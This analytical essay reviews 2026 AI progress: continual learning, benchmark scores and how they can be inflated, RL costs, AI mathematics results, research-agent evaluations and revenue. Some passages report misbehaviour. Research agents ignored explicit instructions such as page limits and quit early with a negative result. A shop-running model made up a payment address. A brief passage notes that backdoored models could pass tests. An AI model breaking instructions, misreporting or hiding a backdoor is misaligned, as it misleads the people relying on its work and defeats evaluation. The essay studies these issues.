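Patel also predicts that companies will release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Under continual learning, it would have lost four months of experience by waiting. In the simple model, if experience arrives at a constant rate, a rival with 16 months of experience would be 15% ahead of a company with 12 months if a is 0.5, and 3% ahead if a is 0.1. The research loop, however, gives companies a reason to wait. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that Thibault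 Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its release and had brought some plans forward by six months. If a is small, the benefit of using a model privately for research could easily exceed the benefit of early experience.

### What usage data has been worth so far

Usage data has not yet given any company a lasting lead over the other top developers. Patel noted in December 2025 that companies had expected similar advantages from chat users' engagement and from synthetic data, but the leading three still changed places every month or so. His *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks rivals catch up quickly because they can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, though they can't copy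 training tricks that way. They could copy part of what a leader learned from deployment by the same method.

Cursor provides the best evidence for the value of usage data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the company's own coding benchmark, against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. In another comparison, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, while Claude Code with Opus 4.7 cost $4.14. Cursor, a much smaller developer that started from open weights made by the Chinese company Moonshot, had nearly matched the leaders at coding. But the result doesn't separate the effect of usage data from that of Cursor's other training, and a benchmark that Cursor designed may favour its model. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and has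 since bought it, though the price covered the product and its customers as well as its data.

None of this tests the full loop, because no leading company has yet pooled what its main model learns across many kinds of work. The weaker loops of the past did not produce a runaway leader, but that result is less informative about a model that could learn a whole job from each customer.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

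While a model's weights stay fixed, tests run before release apply to the model that customers use. With pooled learning, the next update would make those results out of date. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, up to 144 versions could come out in a month.

Patel therefore proposes monthly or quarterly inspections of AI companies instead of a special test before release. He also argues that governments should not lock in safety rules now, because most proposals assume training ends before deployment begins.

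Inspections alone would miss most versions, so companies would also need automatic tests before each update. Cursor already runs such tests, but they check whether the model has become worse at coding. If testers compared each version only with the previous one, small losses could build up. For example, if every update made a model 0.1% less likely to refuse a dangerous request, and the test allowed changes that small, the refusal rate would fall by about 13% over 144 updates. Testers would also have to compare each version with a fixed standard. Even then, a model with a backdoor could pass every test that did not include the backdoor's trigger.

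Safety methods face the same difficulty. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that much alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend, assumes frozen weights. Patel knows of little research on keeping a model from becoming deceptive or being manipulated while its weights keep changing. He compares the problem to raising children, who need enough good sense to deal with the strange ideas they will meet after leaving home. He also expects models to become more varied as their experience diverges, which would make a test of one company's copy less informative about another's.

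Patel's case for regular inspections doesn't depend on continual learning. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for about four months before the public could, and a test just before public release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use. His case for delaying regulation is weaker. Tests before release remain informative as long as the leading companies keep their main models' weights fixed. A law could require these tests now, and require new ones whenever a model's weights or abilities change by more than a set amount.

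## Recent gains on tests with checkable answers

Most of the evidence that AI is improving quickly also comes from tests, and nearly all of these tests use the same kind of checkable tasks that developers use for RL. One view is that recent progress is superficial and that high scores mostly reflect this overlap. To assess that view, we need to understand how scores can rise without a gain in general ability.

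### How a score can rise without general ability

Developers can train a model for a test without ever seeing its questions. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The foundation keeps the scored puzzles private so that models cannot memorise them, but its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could still get good scores. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, uses a program to pick out the correct solutions, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the cycle. After millions of puzzles, the private ones all resemble something the model has practised.

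The foundation believes this happened to its first two tests, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from a trial of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles written as grids of numbers. In its reasoning, the model referred to green squares for the number 3 and magenta squares for 6. ARC-AGI uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained no reference to the test or its colour code.

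Scores on public questions are even weaker evidence, because a model may have seen the questions in training. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that coding agents came close to the maximum score on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest test. Some of the models were released after the games. The researchers hid the games' names, but a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves, so they treat the results as evidence about the public games only.

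Practice environments can have the same effect. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Anthropic has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 made a much smaller gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from similar games, though the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

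Scores also depend on the harness, the program that feeds a model its input and carries out its actions. A person can build a good deal of strategy into a harness. With one made by hand for a particular ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1%, but it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

Finally, a company can report only its model's best attempt at each problem. A model that solves each problem 60% of the time will solve about 94% of them if the best of three tries counts. This is fair for formal proofs, because a program can pick out the attempt that worked. In most office work, a person would have to read all three attempts to find it.

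### The cost of more reinforcement learning

In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a good argument that gains from RL would soon become too expensive. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he estimated that RL would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Ord began with a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times more computing power to work out its answers raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more in RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL training would need 10,000 times more computing power to raise the score from 20% to 80%, which is twice as many factors of ten. Each GPT generation used about 100 times more computing power for pretraining than the last. Earlier studies suggest that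 matching the gain from one generation would take about 1,000 times more computing power at the answering stage, so matching it through RL training would take about a million times more.

RL is inefficient because a model may write a million tokens and then get feedback only on whether it succeeded, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL on such long tasks yields roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining.

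The early gains added little to the total cost of training because companies had been doing so little RL. By Ord's illustrative figures, a tenfold increase in RL between o1 and its successor o3 might have raised that total by only about 10%. Once RL uses as much computing power as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI seemed to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord calculated that a further gain as large as the one between GPT generations would take five years of the world's electricity, and concluded that companies might have lost the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence.

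Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) called the data behind the estimate thin because Ord had to read slopes off a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis. Better RL algorithms can also change the slope, and at small scales one method more than doubled it. Epoch AI added that the cost of reaching a given ability level falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's models wrote about 43 million tokens to answer 27% of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, they wrote about 5 million to answer the same share.

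In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, Ord expected at most a modest slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027. Scores on tests with checkable answers have since risen faster than almost anyone predicted. This doesn't refute the million-fold estimate, which describes what happens when a developer adds computing power and changes nothing else, because companies also changed many other things. But the estimate was a poor guide to how much progress was left. Ord's point that RL improves only abilities that have verifiable rewards and that companies care enough about to train has held up better. A benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence of untested abilities now than it was when progress came from pretraining.

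### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November

In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers required every game to be new. As a rough check, they treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

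The baseline for each game is the second-best of ten people who played it for the first time. A model's score on a level is that person's number of actions divided by the model's, squared, with a maximum of 100%. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Scores close to zero therefore exaggerate how badly the early models played. A score near 100% means playing about as efficiently as a very good beginner on almost every level.

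| When (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

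The two set-ups differ mostly in memory. In the standard one, the model can keep the notes it chooses to write, but the harness discards its private reasoning after each action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's July test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two of its ordinary product settings switched on. One setting kept the reasoning, and the other summarised old moves instead of cutting them off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move. These settings contain no strategy for any game, which makes them much fairer than a harness built by hand for one. ARC Prize now reports both results, since the standard set-up allows a like-for-like comparison and the adapted one is closer to how people use the models.

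Some of the rise came from removing obstacles that had little to do with discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although its preview version had scored 0.37% on the original test in March. The sample was small, and the text versions were inexact because some of the puzzles are spatial. Still, the result suggests that the models of early 2026 could already work out unfamiliar rules far better than their scores indicated, and that they struggled partly with reading the grid.

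The newer models' efficiency at the games is harder to explain away. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Practice on similar games would help a model guess what kinds of rules to expect, but the model would still have to find out which ones applied.

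A high score doesn't prove general ability, though. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. This score may not be strictly comparable with those in the table, but a system built for one contest came close to the best general models of the autumn. ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra's result is not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

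### Learning a game and keeping what it taught

ARC-AGI-3 provides strong evidence that models can learn within a session. GPT-6 Astra started each game without knowing the aim, worked it out, and used what it learned in the early levels on the later ones. It kept notes in a compact shorthand, listing the coordinates of each control and the order in which to use them. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added rules for combat, then a model of the moving guards. Measured by the number of moves it needed, it learned faster than most people, although models learn far less efficiently than people in training. The best run in the standard set-up cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

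The test measures only that first encounter. Every game is new, and no game depends on an earlier one, so a model could score 100% without being any better at its fiftieth game than at its first. Written notes also work unusually well for these games, because a few lines can hold all the rules. In Epoch AI's board game, where the lessons are harder to write down, the best models gained much less from practice.

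The difference between the two set-ups is also relevant to Patel's argument about learning on the job. The same model scored 37 points lower when it lost its reasoning between moves. If losing a few minutes of thought lowers performance that much, losing the experience of a month's work could lower it much more. But the model got nearly full marks once it could keep its reasoning and summarise what no longer fitted, without any change to its weights.

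### Time horizons and why they are hard to measure

METR tries to put many tests on one scale by timing human experts on each task. A model's time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which it succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the figures from METR's first study, in 2025. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), about five minutes for GPT-4, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, almost four doublings.

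By then the method was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR titled one of its reports *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need many tasks that it fails, and the hardest in the original set were designed to take about eight hours. Longer tasks are expensive to make. A single 40-hour task requires paying an expert for a week to find out how long it takes, and writing a program that can score a week's work automatically.

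Estimates based on only a few such tasks are very uncertain. A model that succeeds on half of all week-long tasks will solve between three and seven in a sample of ten about 90% of the time. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. That result would be unsurprising whether the model's true success rate was 40% or 90%. We can tell from the data that the horizon is now long, but not exactly how long or whether it has started to grow faster.

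METR also measured the horizon only on tidy tasks. It rated their messiness on a scale up to 16, based on factors such as unclear goals and scattered background information. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Messiness made little difference to METR's results within that narrow range. But a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person does in 12 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50-minute horizon but could solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that people often finish in a few minutes.

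### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The year's results on unsolved mathematical problems are much stronger evidence of real ability than any benchmark, because nobody could have trained a model on the answers. The results also vary a good deal.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called the example extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found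 by brute force.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers found simpler proofs within days. The year's two other famous results were OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution and November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

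Before that last proof, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown math videos, discussed with Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson* how an AI might find one. It might see a "lightning bolt" connection between two fields it already knows well. It might build a new theory, as mathematicians did over centuries before anyone could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Or it might just work harder and produce a proof of perhaps a thousand pages from which nobody learns much.

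Sanderson thought lightning bolts suited models best, because their knowledge covers every field in depth. His example was a recent solution to another Erdős problem, on a special type of set of whole numbers, which borrowed a random process from probability theory. An expert who heard the basic idea would know how to continue. Such a solution is impressive, but it isn't what a video editor or an accountant needs. By contrast, Sanderson said that an AI able to create the right new theory would be so intelligent that it would be surprising if this did not carry over to the rest of the economy.

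Three of the year's five results refuted something that many experts had believed, and each refutation took the form of an object, either a counterexample or an algorithm. Searching for such an object favours a system that can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures, and work without commitment to the accepted view. Patel suggested that the unit distance conjecture survived so long partly because people assumed it was true and mostly tried to prove it. Tao's comment rules out blind search for the Jacobian example, so the models must have been good at choosing where to look. People quickly simplified the 3-SAT proof, which suggests that it rested on an idea they could understand and not just a mass of calculation.

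None of this shows that AI can build a theory. Good theories are hard to recognise even for experts. In the podcast, Sanderson tells how Joseph-Louis Lagrange had the idea of studying equations through their symmetries and Évariste Galois developed it about fifty years later, but the academy rejected his papers. About twenty years passed before Joseph Liouville saw their value, and another twenty before Camille Jordan turned them into something like modern group theory. No training program could have rewarded Galois for the idea at the time. Sanderson doubts that a benchmark will ever measure the ability to build theories, and expects to learn about it from how mathematicians describe working with the models.

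Patel added that checkable answers aren't enough for fast progress. Whether an online order went through is easy to check, but a developer can't send a thousand copies of a model through the same live shop's checkout. In mathematics and coding, every attempt can start from the same point, so any difference in outcome must come from what was done differently in the attempt. Patel called such tasks "grindable". Most work isn't grindable, because the customer or the market has changed by the next attempt.

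Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would amount to AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark, and he turned out to be right. People still do most office work, even though AI went on to help settle two of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built the questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, they averaged 86%.

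The drop suggests that the best models have few fixed gaps on these questions but make occasional mistakes on almost any of them. If a model couldn't answer 3% of the questions, asking again would not lower its score. A model that errs at random 3% of the time, however, will get the same question right five times in a row only 86% of the time. A single try mostly hides these mistakes. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks therefore measure how well a model can perform but not how badly.

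Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. That fits *DiG-bench*, where a model that failed at the games did well when it could read them as text. Because the researchers started from known failures, the exam makes models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would. Now that companies have seen these questions, they can train on similar ones, which alone may raise next year's scores.

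### Which gains practice can explain

The superficial reading explains differences between models well when the type of test is familiar. It can account for much of Opus 5's lead in July, for high scores on public games, and probably for most of the progress on ARC-AGI-1 and 2. It also explains why the gains are largest in mathematics and coding, where companies can set up the most practice.

The strict version of this view, that models can only do what they have practised, is wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation came close to it in March, when it wrote that a model's ability to reason depends on its knowledge of the subject, whereas a person's does not. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra outplayed the median person at private games that the foundation had designed to require no subject knowledge. The mathematical results are even stronger evidence against the strict version, because nobody knew the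 answers until the models helped to find them.

A weaker form is still plausible. Models may have learned a general way of solving problems that works when they can try something, find out quickly whether it worked, and try again. ARC-AGI-3 responds to every move, a proof checker or a test suite responds to every draft, and METR's tasks come with a clear goal. Even the best models still make mistakes on easy questions about pictures, which give them nothing to check their answers against. This would be a very broad ability, far more than a collection of separate skills, but it would help much less with work where nobody finds out for months whether a decision was right.

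## Performance on open-ended research and ordinary jobs

No program can score an open-ended research project or most office work, so someone who knows the field has to read and grade the result. Tests graded this way are slow, expensive and rare. The most detailed one in 2026 covered only two research papers.

### Two research questions, six days each

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. They call this method a shadow evaluation. The agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

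One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for GPUs, and a computer with open internet access. It could check how much time and credit it had left at any point. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference.

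On a scale of 1 to 6, the graders gave the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the first paper's experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the second agent concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed. Neither paper was near the borderline, so inconsistent reviewing is unlikely to explain the low scores, although when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

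The agents did much better at engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators asked beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents also started with sensible hypotheses, close to the graders' own first ideas, and dropped attractive claims when the data did not support them.

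The agents went wrong after their first ideas failed. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The detector agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a fundamentally different approach, it wrote a paper arguing that such a detector could not work. Each agent tested its most ambitious idea first, on small or artificial datasets that could not produce clear results, so the agents discarded their best ideas on weak evidence and kept the dullest.

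Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer again recommended rejection. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also broke explicit instructions, including the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified both papers.

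### Missing experience or poor judgement

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or became fixated on an early idea. It also matters which of these failures a model could avoid by learning from experience.

The agents' failure to follow instructions looks like a memory problem. They acknowledged the rules early on but ignored them after summaries had replaced much of the early record. Better notes might fix this without changing the weights.

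The unused time seems to come more from a lack of experience. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn how long work takes from human writing, although an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. A doctoral student learns how fast they work while writing their first paper or two, but a model with frozen weights begins every project without that knowledge. When the team repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the model made the opposite mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Most of its other failures were the same.

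Memory is a less convincing explanation for the ignored feedback, because the criticism was in the agent's input when it chose to add another caveat. The AI reviews listed fatal flaws beside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. People learn to tell these apart partly by having their own papers rejected, so the agents' poor judgement may come from lacking years of such experience. But continual learning would not automatically supply that judgement, because a model that can't tell which criticism matters would also have trouble deciding which lesson to keep.

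The evidence comes from two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative result. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that a runaway superintelligence is imminent, which they disclose. The team released the reviews and as much of the other material as it could. It is unclear how much of AI companies' progress depends on research of this kind and how much comes from steadily improving a known metric.

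The model's age also matters, since Opus 4.8 is now several releases old. The team could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

Anthropic's November report on Mythos 5.2 suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. In one exercise, teams of specialists worked with the model for up to 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing their results without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet the model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work, according to the passages quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz also noted that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, was more impressed and reported getting useful original academic research from Fable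 5.2. Nobody has yet published a shadow evaluation of the newest models that could test his impression.

### Judging research proposals

Choosing what to study is an important part of research taste, meaning judgement about which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and where the researcher felt strongly confident.

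On the resulting 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues randomly sampled scores from researchers in a different discussion pair. The proposal with the higher score was the original favourite 77% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%. The comparison also favoured people, who could talk to one another before settling on a score. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the models used few tokens and could not search the web, so both might have done better with more time and resources.

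Newer models have not closed the gap. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* in November 2026 that once the analysis removes a shortcut that models could use, scores decline over time until they fall below chance, especially for OpenAI's models. He suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy. A model with no preferences would score about 50%, so a score reliably below that would mean the model consistently disagreed with the researchers.

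The researchers' preferences were not very stable either, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before the discussions and filtering. TASTE therefore shows that models don't share the considered opinions of one group of experts, but it can't show which proposals would have led to better research.

Models can learn some of what experts call taste. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), existing judge models did little better than chance at predicting which research ideas scientists would prefer. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings correctly predicted their preferences on novelty in biology 69% of the time, and the trained models matched the scientists better than the scientists matched one another. A company could use such a model to reward another model for good proposals. This would provide a way to check part of a task that otherwise can't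 be checked, but the rewarded model would also learn the experts' mistakes.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores the results of experiments a model chooses, instead of relying on opinion. The model being tested proposes an experiment, a separate model (the same one in every test) writes and runs the code, and the first model reads the results and proposes another. This repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

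Taste is measured by how much computing a model saves compared with an expert. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach some score and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much computing they used, kept doubling about every 14.6 months. So models have quickly become more efficient at reaching a good result, but their final results have improved no faster than before.

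Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. The problem is also fixed in advance, so a model never has to decide whether it is worth solving or whether the result deserves a paper. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at those decisions. Still, the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and beating them at choosing experiments takes more than coding skill.

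### How much of its research OpenAI's agents complete

Sceptics often cite data that OpenAI has published on real research tasks. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded in a random 2% of conversations from January to July, according to the LessWrong discussion of the report. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

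Naam bases his doubts about the research loop on these data. The agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and they reached 80% reliability only on tasks of up to roughly 15 minutes. By contrast, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of three-hour coding tasks. Naam accepts that the tasks differ but thinks the gap is too large to be explained by that difference. Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI counts success, though. A researcher may step in to save time or change the request, so an intervention does not prove that the agent would have failed.

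In November, an OpenAI update, also called *Research acceleration*, reported much higher figures. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones. OpenAI warned that some of the gain may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

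Success varied considerably with the kind of work. Two of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article about the update published on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
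| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Writing code for serving models comes last, even though a program can test whether such code works and how fast it runs, so quick feedback can't be all that matters. Differences in length and difficulty may explain the order, since checking on a training run can be a short job. Agents complete only 29% of the environment-building tasks without help. This matters because a plan to teach models one skill after another would be much cheaper if AI could build the practice environments.

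OpenAI researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited all the core ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some staff said agents lack research taste and produce work that people must check closely.

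Yet 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had only a 2024 model. In separate questions, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep their coding agents for three months. People can evidently find a system extremely useful long before it can do their job alone.

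### Models in ordinary jobs

There is less evidence about work outside AI companies, partly because few groups have published tests of models doing an ordinary job by themselves. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for its staff. Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that Claude sometimes made up the payment address, sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up their cost, and told an employee that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. That model is several generations old, so the episode is better evidence of how oddly a capable model could fail than of what models do now.

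Zapier's AutomationBench tests how well models automate office tasks. eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench* gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 41.4%, compared with 28.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is large, but the best score was still below half. Zapier sells automation software that connects business applications, so it has an interest in the subject.

Most people supervise the models they use. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work or consult for OpenAI. The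 scientists had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

### Revenue, productivity and slow adoption

In December 2025 Patel wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. If he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. His main evidence that it could not was that AI companies' revenue was still four orders of magnitude too low. He dismissed slow adoption as an explanation, calling it a "cope" that hides what models still cannot do.

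By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, the gap is about 300-fold, or two and a half orders of magnitude. Patel's four orders of magnitude would have implied only $3 billion in revenue, less than OpenAI alone earned in 2025. Patel also expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. At the current pace, revenue will reach that level years earlier, mostly from models with frozen weights.

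Revenue is also a poor measure of what models can do, because competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing rather than the wages of the people whose work a model replaces. In *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. At that ratio, $100 billion of revenue would correspond to $3 trillion of human work, though the ratio does not hold everywhere, since nobody would have paid a person for much of the work people give to models. Still, a large gap between revenue and wages could reflect low prices as well as limited ability. Revenue can also overstate ability, because some companies are paying for trials that will never save them anything.

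Official statistics do not yet show a clear jump in output per worker, which would settle part of this question. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI in the United States "debatable and not large". This is about what one would expect from the revenue figures. US output is around $30 trillion a year, so even if Americans had spent the whole $100 billion and each dollar had added two dollars of output, the gain would be less than 0.7%, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

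Another reason Patel expects usefulness to lag is that much of the value in knowledge work comes from the best few percent of workers, so a model that matches the median person adds less than its test scores suggest. By the same reasoning, he expects an explosive effect once models match the best people.

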